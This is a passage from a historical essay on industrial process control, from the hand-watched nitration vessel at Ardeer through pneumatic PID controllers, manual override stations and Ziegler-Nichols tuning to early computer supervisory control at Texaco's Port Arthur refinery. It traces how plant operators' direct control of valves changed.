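# From Pneumatic to Microprocessor Control: How Plant Operators Lost Direct Control

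## What a control loop is and what a plant operator decides

Process control means keeping the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in an industrial plant near the values that make the process safe and the product usable. In 1887, at Nobel's Explosives factory at Ardeer on the west coast of Scotland, one man did this by hand. He sat beside a vessel in which glycerine and acid were reacting to form nitroglycerine, watched a thermometer, and adjusted the cooling water, because the reaction gives off heat and nitroglycerine explodes if it gets too hot. His stool had only one leg, so if he dozed he fell off and woke up. The chemical engineer Martin Pitt calls this "a process control system with an alarm" in *Taking a Look Back at Control*.

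Few plants run that way now. In the first half of the twentieth century, air-powered controllers took over much of the routine adjusting, and between the late 1950s and the late 1980s digital computers replaced them. Operators went from moving valves to supervising programs. It is hard to say how much control they lost, and when, because the man on the stool was doing several things at once.

Dolan and Oglethorpe (1996), in *Explosives in the Service of Man*, a history of the factory, describe the stool as almost a logo for dynamite manufacture. The trick may be much older than dynamite. Jeacocke (1999), in *Still Nothing New Under The Sun*, found that charcoal burners had sat on upright logs for the same reason two or three centuries earlier.

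The best account of what the operator did when the thermometer rose is *The Great Dynamite Factory at Ardeer*, by H. J. W. Dam, a journalist who toured the works in 1897. The vessel was a lead cylinder five feet across and six feet deep, holding about two and a half tons of mixed acid. Over fifty-five minutes a spray fed in 700 pounds of glycerine, which became about 1,500 pounds of nitroglycerine, while cold water ran constantly through a jacket and four coils of pipe. If the temperature rose above 22 °C, the operator let in more air and shut off the glycerine. If more air and water did not stop the rise, he shouted "Stand by" to a second man below. If the temperature still kept rising, he shouted "Let her go", and the second man opened a valve that swept the whole charge into a "drowning-tank" of water down the hill. Both men then ran for cover behind the earth banks.

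### The basic loop

Ardeer was a process plant, a works where material flows through vessels and pipes and comes out chemically or physically different. Refineries and paper mills are process plants too. The man on the stool was an operator, the person on shift who runs the plant. The engineers who design a plant's controls, and in later decades program them, are usually not operators, and much of the history depends on that division of roles.

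The thermometer was a sensor, a device that measures some quantity in the process. The taps on the water, air and glycerine lines were valves, which open or close to change a flow. Engineers call any device that acts on the process an actuator, but in most plants the actuator is a valve. The man connected the sensor to the valves. When he opened the water, the mixture cooled and the mercury fell, and he judged from the fall whether to open the water further or leave it alone. Using the measured result of one action to guide the next is called feedback. A control loop consists of a sensor, a valve, and a person or device that uses the sensor's reading to adjust the valve and hold one measured quantity near a target.

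The target has a name as well, the setpoint. Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, a survey for computer scientists who had never seen a refinery, describes the loop as a comparison repeated over and over. Write *r* for the setpoint and *y* for the sensor's reading. The error is

*e* = *r* − *y*

and a controller is whatever turns the error into a valve position *u* by some rule, *u* = *f*(*e*), where the rule may also take account of what the error was a minute ago. Suppose a vessel should sit at 18 °C and the thermometer reads 20. The error is −2, and a sensible rule opens the cooling valve. When the reading has come down to 19 the error is −1, and the rule asks for less extra cooling. (Strictly, Ardeer's 22 degrees was a ceiling and not a setpoint. The man had to stay under it, and nobody minded by how much.)

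Smith sorts the quantities in a plant into four kinds, and the nitrating house has all of them. Controlled variables are those someone wants to hold at a chosen value, here the temperature of the mixture. Manipulated variables are those someone can adjust, here the flows of water, air and glycerine. Disturbances affect the process but nobody can adjust them; Dam mentions "vagaries in the glycerin". Intermediate variables, such as the temperature of the water in the jacket, give useful clues about what is happening in between.

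Feedback is needed because of disturbances. An operator who followed a recipe and always opened the cooling water by the same amount would do well until a bad batch of glycerine arrived. If he watched the thermometer instead, he could add cooling when the reading rose, without first knowing that the glycerine was bad. But because feedback relies on the reading, a loop reacts only after the reading has moved, and it is no better than its sensor.

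A control loop does not need a person to run it. Pitt traces the first feedback device to Ktesibios, a Greek engineer who around 270 BC used a float valve to keep the water in a tank at a constant level, as the float in a toilet cistern does today. In 1880 William Fisher, an engineer at an American waterworks, spent more than twenty-four hours adjusting valves by hand to keep the water pressure steady while the fire service fought a large fire. Afterwards he invented a governor that held the pressure automatically, and founded a company to sell it.

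A modern control loop has two modes, manual and automatic. In manual mode the operator sets the valve position, *u*, as Fisher did during the fire. In automatic mode the operator sets the target, *r*, and the controller works out *u*, as Fisher's governor later did. Most industrial controllers let the operator switch between the two. Automatic mode is attractive partly because it reduces the number of operators a plant needs. By Smith's account, a typical plant had anywhere from a few controllers to a hundred or more, and no company was going to hire a hundred people to adjust valves by hand.

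### Four powers that share one name

Saying that an operator "controls" a plant may mean that the operator moves the valve, chooses the target, changes the rule, or stops the plant. One person can do all four or several people can divide them, and machines can take them over decades apart.

Most people picture an operator's power as moving the valve. The man at Ardeer had this power completely, because he controlled the water directly by hand. The strong form of this power is direct control, which is the ability to move a valve or other actuator without a program having to carry out or permit the command. Putting a loop in automatic does not by itself take direct control away. The operator stops using it for the moment, but still has it if he can switch to manual and then position the valve without going through a program.

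The man on the stool had full control of the valves, but he probably had less say over the target temperature than later operators had over their setpoints. Jeacocke writes that workers drowned the batch if it passed a "predetermined" temperature, and Dam describes a factory of "innumerable rules, and the strictest discipline". Someone senior had probably fixed the 22 degrees, and the watcher had little or no say in it. An operator facing a wall of controllers in automatic may change setpoints every few minutes and go a whole shift without positioning a valve.

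At Ardeer, the rule connecting the reading to the valve was an instruction a man had to remember: above 22, more air and no glycerine. Changing the rule meant giving him a new instruction. In a plant with separate controllers, the rule is built into the hardware, and Smith complains that every change of strategy meant changing the instruments. In a plant run by a computer, the rule is a program, and most changes are made by editing it. This made rules much easier to change for anyone who could edit the program. O*NET OnLine's *Chemical Plant and System Operators*, the US government's current profile of the job, lists nineteen tasks, from turning valves and moving control settings to defrosting frozen valves with steam hoses, but changing the control program is not one of them.

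In a serious emergency, the most important power is the power to stop the plant, and even in 1897 it did not belong entirely to one person. The watcher decided to drown the charge and the man below opened the valve, though if the heat rose too fast for drowning, the watcher was to pull the valve himself and run. Modern accounts disagree about who decides. Ian Nimmo (2008), in *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer*, writes that the control-room operator is solely responsible for abnormal situations and, when necessary, for deciding to shut down. In the O*NET OnLine profile, operators regulate or shut down equipment in emergencies "as directed by supervisory personnel". Nimmo is a consultant on control-room design, writing partly about how the job ought to be, and the O*NET profile averages over many kinds of chemical plant, so both may be right about different sites. Shutdowns that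 happen without anyone deciding are also common, and neither account describes them.

When operators lost control depends on what control means. If it means moving valves from minute to minute, they lost it early, before any computer. The second part of Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control* tells a story from 1951 about an American company designing a refinery for a country in Asia. The officials in charge asked the designers to remove most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and working valves, and said they would accept poorer performance in return. The designers studied the request and replied that it was impossible, because a refinery could no longer run without automatic control. The story gives no names and is perhaps a little too neat, but the date is believable.

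If control means choosing targets, the relevant period starts in 1959, when computers began to adjust setpoints. If it means direct control of the valve, the important date for each plant is when it lost the last route to the valve that bypassed the software, and some plants still have such a route. Nimmo's memory of the control room supports separating these two meanings. He writes that operators' roles and responsibilities stayed the same when electronic controllers replaced pneumatic ones, but changed when a computer and its software replaced the physical controllers, so the arrival of new equipment does not reliably show when the job changed.

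### The dates

Pneumatic controllers, which work on compressed air, were standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries from the early 1940s, and by 1950 all the major instrument makers sold them, according to Stuart Bennett's *Control and the Digital Computer* (2002). Computers reached the plants at the end of the 1950s, at first only to record and display data. In March 1959, however, a computer at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, sent its output back to the process without a person relaying it, which engineers call closing the loop.

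| Date | What changed | What it meant for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| By the 1940s | Pneumatic control becomes standard | A controller moves the valve; the operator sets the target and can switch to manual |
| 1959 | First closed-loop control by a digital computer in industry, at Port Arthur | The computer adjusts nine setpoints and drives five valve outputs itself |
| 1962 | Direct digital control, at Monsanto in the United States and ICI in Britain | The computer does the work of the separate controllers |
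| 1975 | Distributed control systems built on microprocessors | Many small digital controllers on a network; screens begin to replace the panel |
| Late 1980s | Digital systems dominate new installations | Most new control rooms run on software |

The three sources for the 1962 entry agree on the year but not the place. Bennett puts Monsanto's trial at an ethylene unit in Texas City. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* puts it at an ethylene plant in Louisiana, and Terrence McMahon (2005), in *Three decades of DCS technology*, puts it at an ammonia plant in Luling, Louisiana. According to Pitt, Monsanto had a computer running an ammonia plant in 1960, so someone may have misremembered two projects as one.

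"About thirty years" is a fair estimate of how long the change took, counting from Port Arthur to 1989. The starting date is fairly solid, but the end date is a judgement, and the best figures supporting it are for sales. McMahon's figures put American manufacturers' shipments of distributed control systems at $420 million in 1981 and just over $1 billion in 1989. In 1972, at the height of the older technology, shipments of all process control instruments together also came to about $1 billion. Inflation makes that comparison less impressive, and shipments measure what companies were buying, which was some way ahead of what their operators were using. Still, distributed control systems did not exist before 1975, and by 1989 they were a billion-dollar business and the sellers of the older controllers had switched to them.

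Thirty years is the better figure for an account of what operators decided, because it includes the years when computers were already determining setpoints behind panels that looked much the same as before. A shorter period is reasonable for the replacement of the panel by the screen. Distributed systems first appeared in 1975 and were dominant in less than fifteen years, and McMahon remarks that no market analyst had expected the older controllers to disappear so quickly or so completely. The thirty-year figure also describes the industry as a whole. A single unit could change over in one project, and its operators would have experienced the change rather suddenly.

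Old and new controls ran side by side throughout. Many of the early computers that moved valves had conventional controllers as backup, and Smith notes that the backup was often a complete second system, which cancelled the savings on hardware. Plants also replaced their controls one unit at a time. During the 1980s the refinery at Wood River, Illinois, put Honeywell's digital system on its utilities, two distilling units and its gas plants. The Wood River Refinery Museum records that the system replaced a mixture of electronic and pneumatic controls there. Control's *Were the past century's modernization projects really about headcount* describes such projects as common well into the 1990s.

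Some pneumatic equipment stayed in use. In 1999, *Single-loop and Pneumatic Technologies Hold Strong*, in the trade magazine Control Engineering, still called pneumatic loop controllers a prominent part of process control. A friend of Pitt's in the trade had customers who were still asking for spare parts for pneumatic systems many decades old. American gas producers run many controllers on the pressure of the gas itself, so they need no air compressor, but the controllers leak methane. The EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its 2024 rule for the industry treats these controllers as a significant source of methane emissions.

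## How a pneumatic controller worked and how an operator overrode it

A pneumatic controller compared a reading with a target and used compressed air to move a valve, as an operator had done by hand. It needed no electricity, which mattered in a refinery, where a spark can start a fire. In *Process Control*, the control theorist Åström lists safety among the reasons plants chose air, and adds that the equipment was flexible and cheap.

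Automatic regulators were common before this, but in most of them the sensor itself pushed the valve. Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID Controller*, calls these "direct controllers" and points out that they had only the force the sensor could supply. A thermometer can bend a thin metal tube, but it cannot force a large steam valve shut. In the pneumatic controllers that eventually succeeded, the sensor only had to move a light strip of metal, and compressed air moved the valve.

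### From the sensor to the valve

Suppose steam heats a vessel, and a controller has to keep the contents at 150 °C by adjusting the steam valve. The sensor moves a light strip, called the flapper, in front of a nozzle. Air passes through a narrow restriction and then blows out of the nozzle. The closer the flapper is to the nozzle, the less air escapes and the higher the pressure behind the nozzle. In this example, a falling temperature brings the flapper closer.

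The operator sets the target by turning a knob that shifts the same linkage. In a Foxboro controller of about 1922, a cam shifted it. The flapper's position then depends on the error.

The nozzle passes far too little air to drive a big valve, so its pressure works an air relay, a small valve that admits a much larger flow from the main supply. Pitt traces the idea to Joseph Booth, an organ builder. In 1827 Booth made each organ key open a small air valve, which made compressed air open a big one, so the keys took less effort to press.

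The relay's output travels down a tube to the steam valve and presses on a flexible diaphragm, which pushes the valve's stem against a spring. The stem stops where the two forces balance, so each pressure corresponds to one valve position. A pressure of 15 pounds per square inch (psi) on a diaphragm of 100 square inches exerts 1,500 pounds of force.

By convention the signal runs from 3 to 15 psi. At 3 psi this steam valve is shut, at 15 it is fully open, and at 9 it is half open. For any pressure *p*,

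position = (*p* − 3) / 12

so 12 psi means 75%. Measurements use the same scale. A transmitter on the vessel, with a range of 0 to 200 °C, reports 150 °C to the control room as 12 psi.

On an earlier range of 0 to 10 psi, a reading of zero could mean either a cold vessel or a broken pipe. On the newer scale, any reading below 3 psi means a fault. Pitt says the newer scale was also chosen because the flapper and nozzle respond most evenly when the top of the range is five times the bottom.

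A simple pneumatic controller responded to a broken measurement line just as it would to a cold vessel, by opening the steam valve. The fault signal was therefore useful only if an operator noticed the recorder pen below the bottom of the chart and took the loop out of automatic.

### Feedback inside the controller

Bennett credits Edgar Bristol of the American instrument maker Foxboro with inventing the flapper and nozzle in the winter of 1913–14. Åström credits Johnson with inventing it in 1885, and Bristol with putting it into controllers. Bristol's first design ran on vacuum and drew dirt into its narrow tubes, so Foxboro changed to pressure.

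The early controllers were much too sensitive. In Foxboro's, a 1% change in the reading, measured against full scale, swung the back pressure across its entire range. The change in reading that moves the valve from one end of its travel to the other is called the proportional band. With a 1% band on a 0 to 200 °C instrument, a change of two degrees would take the steam valve from shut to wide open. The vessel would overheat, the valve would slam shut, the vessel would cool too far, and the cycle, which plant workers call hunting, would start again.

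By 1927 Foxboro had widened the band to between 5% and 7% by setting the flapper at a slight angle, so it closed off the air more gradually. Two years later, Foxboro was still telling customers in a bulletin that gentler action reduced accuracy.

Clesson Mason had modified control equipment with elastic bands and springs while working at a petroleum plant, and then joined Foxboro. In September 1930 he applied to patent a controller that fed some of the output air back to a bellows, a small metal concertina that expands under pressure, which was linked to the flapper. When the temperature fell, the flapper moved towards the nozzle and the output pressure rose. The rising pressure expanded the bellows, which pushed the flapper most of the way back. The flapper came to rest where the two movements nearly cancelled, with the output pressure proportional to the distance the sensor had moved the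 flapper.

A little algebra shows why this worked so well. Write *A* for the raw amplification of the nozzle and relay, *x* for the sensor's movement, *u* for the output, and *b* for the fraction of the output that the bellows feeds back. Then

*u* = *A*(*x* − *bu*), which rearranges to *u* = *x* · *A* / (1 + *Ab*)

With *A* = 100 and *b* = 0.5, the output is 1.96 times the input. If dirt in the nozzle halves *A* to 50, the output is still 1.92 times the input, a change of only 2%. Åström's slides describe this as "good subsystems from bad components". Harold Black used the same principle to steady telephone amplifiers, and Bennett says Mason arrived at it independently.

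### Proportional, integral and derivative action

The full rule that pneumatic controllers came to follow is

*u* = *u*₀ + *K* [ *e* + (1/*T*ᵢ) ∫ *e* d*t* + *T*ₔ (d*e*/d*t*) ]

Here *u* is the valve position, *e* is the error (setpoint minus reading), and *u*₀ is the position the valve takes when the other terms are zero. The gain *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts. Inside the brackets, the first term responds to the present error, the integral to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative to how fast the error is changing. The initials of proportional, integral and derivative give the PID controller its name. (For a cooling valve the sign of *K* is reversed, since a hot vessel needs the valve opened.)

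A controller with only the proportional term has a defect called offset. Measure everything in percent of full range, and suppose that

*u* = 50% + 2 × *e*

The error is zero while the vessel needs the valve at 50%. When colder feed arrives, the valve has to be at 60%. The formula only gives 60% if 2 × *e* is 10%, so the error has to be 5% for as long as the cold feed lasts. On the 0 to 200 °C instrument, 5% is ten degrees, so even with the controller working as designed, the vessel settles at 140 °C when the setpoint is 150 °C.

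Raising the gain shrinks the offset. A gain of 20 would reduce the error to half a percent, but a gain that high may bring back the hunting. So the operator removed the offset by hand. He could turn an adjustment that raised the valve's zero-error position from 50% to 60%, or, as Pitt describes, move the setpoint to 160 °C so that the vessel settled at the 150 °C he wanted. Either way, this was manual reset, and he had to repeat it whenever the feed or the weather changed enough.

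Mason automated that job too. According to Pitt, he saw that proportional control did not suit flow loops, ran experiments in which he observed how he worked the valve by hand, and designed an air circuit to do the same. Foxboro called this integral action "automatic reset" and in 1931 began selling it together with proportional action in the Stabilog controller.

In the usual form of the circuit, a second bellows opposes the first, and the output air reaches it only through a fine restriction, so its pressure follows the output slowly. Call that slow pressure *s*. The output is then *u* = *Ke* + *s*, and *s* creeps towards *u* at a rate set by the restriction:

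*T*ᵢ d*s*/d*t* = *u* − *s* = *Ke*

Therefore *s* is the error accumulated over time, multiplied by *K*/*T*ᵢ. It stops changing only when the error is zero. In the example, with *K* = 2 and *T*ᵢ = 10 minutes, an error of 5% makes *s* rise by 1% a minute at first, then more slowly as the vessel warms up, until *s* has gone from 50% to 60% and the offset has disappeared. The bellows continuously makes the correction that the operator had made with the adjustment.

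Mason left no formal report setting out the benefits of his invention as clearly as Black did for his, and the story of his self-observation may sound embellished. Bennett's history makes it believable, because other inventors were doing much the same. Morris Leeds, founder of the instrument maker Leeds & Northrup, is said to have argued in 1912 that a controller must take account of everything a good operator does. In 1922 Nicolas Minorsky analysed how a good helmsman steers a ship and derived all three terms from it. Engineers of the time had little theory to use, and much of their practice rested on watching skilled people at work. A. Ivanoff wrote in 1933 that automatic temperature control was "a vast practical edifice on negligible theoretical foundations".

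Electrical controllers with two motors and a set of gears had combined the two terms in the late 1920s, before the Stabilog did. The Stabilog sold poorly until 1934, when Foxboro relaunched it with a brochure explaining how it worked. It eventually succeeded partly because its new welded steel bellows survived constant flexing. An earlier air circuit of Mason's had reportedly given good control in a refinery until the flexing cracked its diaphragms and the system had to be removed.

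Ralph Clarridge, at the rival Taylor Instrument Companies, discovered derivative action by accident. He had once put a restriction in the feedback line of a proportional controller and noticed that the output gave a large "kick" whenever he changed the setpoint suddenly. The restriction delayed the air going to the bellows, so for a moment nothing restrained the flapper.

Clarridge later had to control the temperature of a machine that shredded cellulose for rayon. As the cellulose turned from lumps into fluff, it insulated the thermometer, so the readings lagged further behind the true temperature and a controller with proportional and integral action oscillated. Clarridge remembered the kick and tried the restriction. It worked, because a controller that pushes hard while the error is growing and eases off as it shrinks can make up for some of the delay. Taylor named the effect "pre-act".

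Pitt dates the invention to 1931, while Bennett dates the plant test to March 20, 1935. Bennett's date is probably the better one for the plant, because it is more precise and he cites a company history and a memoir by one of Taylor's engineers. Taylor supplied pre-act only by special order until 1939, when it included all three terms in a redesigned controller, the Fulscope.

### Setting the three knobs

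Customers could adjust each of the Fulscope's three terms on site with a knob, but they had no reliable method for choosing the settings. Foxboro's competing model reduced the difficulty by offering only four factory settings for the integral and derivative terms.

Taylor assigned two of its staff, John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols, to the problem. They experimented with pneumatic controllers connected to an air-powered model of a process, and used a mechanical calculating machine for the harder mathematics. Their papers of 1942 and 1943 gave users two tests to choose from. In one, the user puts the loop in manual, moves the valve by a small step, and measures how long the reading takes to respond and how fast it then rises.

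The other test keeps the loop in automatic. The user turns off the integral and derivative terms and gradually raises the gain until the reading swings up and down by a constant amount. The gain at that point is *K*ᵤ, and the time for one full swing is *T*ᵤ. The user calculates the settings from these two numbers.

| Controller | Gain *K* | Integral time *T*ᵢ | Derivative time *T*ₔ |
|---|---|---|---|
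| Proportional only | 0.5 *K*ᵤ | none | none |
| Proportional and integral | 0.45 *K*ᵤ | *T*ᵤ / 1.2 | none |
| All three terms | 0.6 *K*ᵤ | *T*ᵤ / 2 | *T*ᵤ / 8 |

If the vessel's temperature starts to swing steadily at a gain of 8, with each swing taking twelve minutes, the Ziegler-Nichols rules give a gain of 3.6 and an integral time of ten minutes for a controller with proportional and integral action. Ziegler and Nichols wanted each swing after a disturbance to be about a quarter as high as the one before, so an overshoot of four degrees would be followed by one of about one degree and then by almost none.

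The method requires making a working plant oscillate on purpose, which is not always wise, and it works less well where there is a long delay between the valve and the sensor. G. H. Cohen and G. A. Coon, also at Taylor, offered different settings for such processes in the 1950s. Despite these limits, someone who had never run a particular unit could now tune its controllers in an afternoon with a chart recorder and a short table. Tuning had previously taken trial and error and a good deal of experience.

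Computers later calculated the same three terms (proportional, integral and derivative) without compressed air. In *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, Hägglund and Guzmán rank the PID controller alongside other major inventions in history.

### Taking the valve by hand

The operator overrode the controller with a switch and a knob, usually on the front of the controller, which engineers called the hand/automatic station. The switch connected the valve's air line to the controller in automatic and to a small pressure regulator in manual. The operator set the regulator's pressure with the knob. At 9 psi the steam valve went to half open, and at 12 psi to three quarters. The regulator was little more than a spring and a valve, with no program between the knob and the steam valve, so the operator had direct control from the control room. On many panels, a technician could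 remove the controller for repair while the operator held the valve in position in manual.

Switching to manual control took some care. Suppose the controller was sending 10.2 psi, which kept the valve at 60%, and the hand regulator was still at 6 psi from its last use. If the operator just threw the switch, the valve would jump to 25% and the vessel would start to cool. So he first compared the two pressures on the gauges, turned the regulator's knob until they matched, and then moved the switch. Many stations had a middle switch position that sealed the valve's air line, which held the valve still while he matched the pressures.

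Switching back to automatic was more awkward, because the slow bellows in a controller with integral action kept filling or emptying during manual operation as long as any error remained. After an hour in manual, the controller's output might be at one end of its range, and an operator who switched back without checking would send the valve there too. To prevent this, the operator moved the setpoint to the current reading, made sure the controller's output matched the hand pressure, switched over, and then gradually brought the setpoint back. Makers later reduced this work by having the slow bellows follow the valve's pressure during manual operation. Digital controllers now do the matching in software.

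The knob on the panel worked only if air could reach the valve, but operators had two cruder methods out in the plant. Some control valves had a handwheel that moved the stem by a screw, whatever the air pressure. Many also had a bypass, a pipe around the control valve with its own hand-operated valve. An operator could take the control valve out of service by closing the shut-off valves on either side of it, and regulate the flow by hand through the bypass. The person at the wheel was often too far from the panel to see the chart, so one operator might turn the wheel while another called out the reading.

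In the 1920s, operators routinely used a hand-set bypass. Bennett writes that because the early controllers were so sensitive, many manufacturers recommended splitting the steam into two streams, one adjusted by the controller and the other set by an operator. When the load or the setpoint changed a lot, the operator moved the hand valve and the controller made the remaining adjustment. Better controllers made this arrangement unnecessary, and operators then used the bypass only when equipment broke.

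### When the air failed

Pitt notes that one attraction of pneumatic control was that a common air reservoir could serve many valves. Sharing a reservoir also meant that many valves could fail together. If the compressors stopped and the reservoir ran down, the operator at the panel lost both the automatic controllers and the hand regulators, because they drew on the same air supply.

The springs then moved the valves in the directions engineers had chosen in advance. A fuel or steam valve normally closed when it lost air, so that heating stopped, and a cooling-water valve normally opened. If the engineers had chosen well, a complete loss of air left the plant shut in and cooling down without anyone having to intervene. A partial loss could make the charts very confusing for a few minutes, because as the pressure fell, a valve that needed 14 psi to stay open would begin to close while another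 that needed only 6 psi still worked normally.

| What failed | What the valve did | What the operator could still use |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | Went wherever the faulty output sent it | The hand regulator on the panel |
| The line from the sensor | Moved as if the reading had fallen to the bottom of the scale | The hand regulator, guided by other instruments |
| The line to the valve | Went to its spring position | The handwheel or bypass at that valve |
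| The whole air supply | Every valve went to its spring position | Handwheels and bypasses, one valve at a time |

In *Automatic Control and Instrumentation for Hazardous Processes*, Isaac gives designers a general warning that automatic control can itself introduce special hazards, which they have to anticipate. The warning applies here, and plants commonly kept spare compressors and large air receivers for this reason. Even so, in the emergency in the last row of the table, the operator could override everything by hand but had very little time to walk round to the overrides.

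### Dependence before computers

American industry bought automatic controllers quickly. Bennett estimates that manufacturers sold more than 75,000 in the United States between 1925 and 1935, mostly simple on-off devices. He says managers were so convinced of their value that they put up with the faults and bought the improved models later. Between 1930 and 1940, according to Pitt, automatic controls doubled the refining capacity that a dollar of investment could buy.

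If Pitt's story of the Asian refinery is true, by 1951 refineries could no longer return to manual control, even for a client willing to hire thousands of people. No digital computer was yet controlling any refinery, so the dependence in the story is entirely on devices like the Stabilog.

Pitt does not say where the story comes from. It likely comes from a group of articles on automatic control in Scientific American (September 1952). One of them, "An Automatic Chemical Plant" by Eugene Ayres, is about refineries, and its summary calls them "not quite fully automatic". Right after the story, Pitt quotes the same magazine, also from 1952, on Britain's failure to understand automatic control. This evidence is only circumstantial, but if Ayres is the source, the story was in print about a year after the event and is more than shop-floor folklore.

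The designers' answer is easy to believe. A person can hold the level in a big tank by hand because it changes slowly. Flows and pressures can change in seconds, and moving one valve disturbs the loops next to it, so a hundred people each correcting their own gauge would spend much of the day correcting for one another's changes. The equipment had probably changed too. In the 1920s, operators troubled by hunting would add a tank or a flow restrictor to steady the plant. Once controllers could steady it, designers could save money by leaving out some of those tanks, but this also left operators less time to react.

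The switch on the panel gave the operator less power than it seemed to. He could put any loop in manual, and perhaps several at once during a bad night, and control the valves directly. But he could not keep the refinery running with every loop in manual, because the plant as a whole already depended on its controllers.

### From air to wires

As the number of instruments grew, so did the bundles of tubing that ran into the control room. Wires were easier to install, and instrument makers began to offer electronic transmitters with a signal of 10 to 50 milliamps (mA). When transistors made lower power practical, 4 to 20 mA became the standard. As on the old scale, the top is five times the bottom, the midpoint (12 mA) means 50%, and a reading below the bottom (4 mA) means a fault.

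Electronic instruments were also faster, because a change in pressure takes time to travel down a long tube. Farmer (2021), in *A 1978 Perspective on Control Systems Future*, recalls that greater accuracy and quicker response drew refineries to them before computers were in wide use. Farmer, an engineer, spent part of the 1970s modernising a refinery built in the early 1950s. In 1978 his project replaced a pneumatic pressure transmitter that had been in service there for 26 years.

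Electronic controllers changed very little for the operator. They calculated the same three terms as the Stabilog, but with amplifiers and capacitors instead of bellows and restrictions. Each had a setpoint knob and a switch for manual and automatic, and in manual the operator set a current instead of a pressure. Most valves still ran on air, so a small converter near each one turned the current into a pressure of 3 to 15 psi. The plant now needed both electricity and compressed air to keep its loops working, but the handwheels and bypasses stayed in place.

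Farmer writes that by 1976 it was becoming clear that even the best repairman of pneumatic instruments would struggle to earn a living unless he learned something new. Buyers could still mix different makers' equipment, as they had for years. Fitting a Taylor controller in a plant full of Foxboro equipment had been only a minor problem, but Farmer predicted in 1978 that it would become impossible once control moved to the makers' new consoles.

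## How computers took over setpoints and then valves

Companies installed the first digital computers in refineries and chemical plants beside panels that already worked, and kept the existing controllers. Between 1954 and 1962, engineers gave the computers one task after another, ending with control of the valves. Stout and Williams (1995) write in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* that the main concepts were fairly well established by the early 1950s, but that applications had to wait for computers that were small, reliable and relatively cheap.

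In July 1959 the ISA Journal, a magazine for instrument engineers, printed a guide to the steps toward computer control, written by an employee of the computer maker Burroughs. *Process Computer Control* (Freilich, 1959) starts with machines that only kept records and ends with a computer that might one day replace the controllers themselves.

| Step | What the computer receives | What it sends | What the operator does | If the computer stops |
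|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data logging | Instrument readings | Typed records and warnings | Runs the plant from the panel as before | The typed records stop |
| Operating guides | Instrument readings | Calculated yields, losses and efficiencies, on paper | Reads them and resets the controllers | He works without the guides |
| Supervisory control | Readings, production targets and costs | New setpoints for the controllers | Watches, and handles whatever the program does not cover | The controllers hold the last setpoints |
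| Direct digital control (DDC) | Readings and setpoints | Movements of the valves | Enters setpoints and watches | Every loop loses its controller, unless there is a backup |

### Records and advice

A data logger turned instrument readings into numbers and typed them out. It could also add up flows and check readings against limits. On the general-purpose computers that Freilich describes, such a check took nine instructions. The computer read pressure number 18, for example, scaled it, subtracted the limit, printed the reading if the result was positive, and then went on to number 19. The operator could type in the limit at a keyboard.

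Loggers came into wide use in the oil and chemical industries in 1954. Freilich thought they rarely paid for themselves in ordinary production. A logger affected the plant no more than a chart recorder did, and if the logger broke down, the operator still had the charts.

Engineers hoped for more from operating guides. The panel showed temperatures, pressures and flows, but the company's profit also depended on things it did not show, such as the yield or how fast the catalyst was wearing out. Office staff could calculate these from the log sheets, but the plant had often changed by the time the answer came back. An on-line computer, connected to the instruments, could calculate them while they were still useful. The operator read the results and reset the controllers himself.

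Early in 1956 engineers from DuPont and Burroughs sent about ten measurements from a chemical process at Niagara Falls down a telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia, which calculated yield, production rate and losses. As far as Freilich knew, nobody had run a digital computer in step with a chemical process before. That August, engineers sent readings from a new boiler near Pittsburgh to a computer in New York by teletype and got the results back within an hour. They made 322 test runs in less than a month. The two temporary installations showed that the calculations could keep up with a plant, but not that they helped operators run it better.

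The operator formally kept full control, since he still chose every setpoint and could ignore the printout. But he now based his choices on figures he could not have worked out himself during a shift, and if he always followed them, the computer could be wired to change the setpoints without him.

### The computer sets the targets

In supervisory control, engineers connected the computer's output to the setpoints of ordinary pneumatic or electronic controllers, which still moved the valves from second to second.

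Phister (1959), in *How To Plan Computer Control*, explains how such a computer arrived at its setpoints. Phister was director of engineering at the company that made the RW-300, the computer in many of the earliest projects. His engineers began with an equation:

profit = value of products − cost of raw materials − operating costs

They left out fixed costs, because setpoints don't affect them. They added the plant's limits, such as a reactor that must stay below 500 psi. They also added equations relating product quality to everything that affects it, which were the hardest to derive. The computer measured the disturbances and solved for the setpoints that gave the most profit within the limits. It repeated this every two minutes, or every hour, depending on how fast the process responded.

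Phister admitted that the equations would be approximate, but argued that applying them all day would still give better results than an operator with a "limited, qualitative understanding of process operation". Other engineers tried to do without equations. Westinghouse's OPCON computer made a small change, measured whether the result was better, and chose the next change accordingly. Freilich saw that this would be very slow where a process took hours to respond, and that something else was likely to change before the result came in.

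A complete system cost $200,000 to $300,000, including engineering and changes to the instruments. Phister's rule of thumb was that the expected improvement should be worth at least half the system's cost every year. For a $250,000 system and a hoped-for gain of 5%, a plant had to add at least $2.5 million a year to the value of its raw materials, so only large units qualified.

Freilich's steps also became a procedure for installing a single computer. In Phister's plan, the computer at first only logged readings while engineers looked for wiring mistakes. Next it ran the real control program but printed its setpoints as advice. For days or weeks, the operators examined the advice and made the adjustments by hand. When they and the engineers trusted it, the engineers connected the outputs to the controllers one at a time. An operator could go from choosing the setpoints to watching a computer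 choose them in a couple of months, with his approval at each stage.

The computers of 1959 broke down too often to run a plant unattended. Freilich argued that the operator was there to override them in unusual conditions or during maintenance, which "makes this system feasible from the standpoint of the reliability of existing hardware". The operator, whom earlier controllers had assisted, became the backup that made an unreliable computer acceptable.

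When the computer stopped, auxiliary devices would hold the setpoints where they were, and the operator would take over. This might happen only every couple of months, so Phister wanted companies to drill operators regularly in running the plant without the computer. He also worried about small faults, such as the failure of a single resistor, which would leave the computer running but working incorrectly.

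### Port Arthur and Luling

Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur was the first to close the loop in this way. Its RW-300 controlled a unit that turned propylene gas into gasoline, adjusting it once an hour. Pitt gives the price as $98,000, which is probably for the computer alone. He writes that propylene conversion rose from 80% to 91% and that the machine paid for itself in less than three years. On those figures, the unconverted share fell by more than half. The Computer History Museum adds that the refinery spent less on replacing catalyst.

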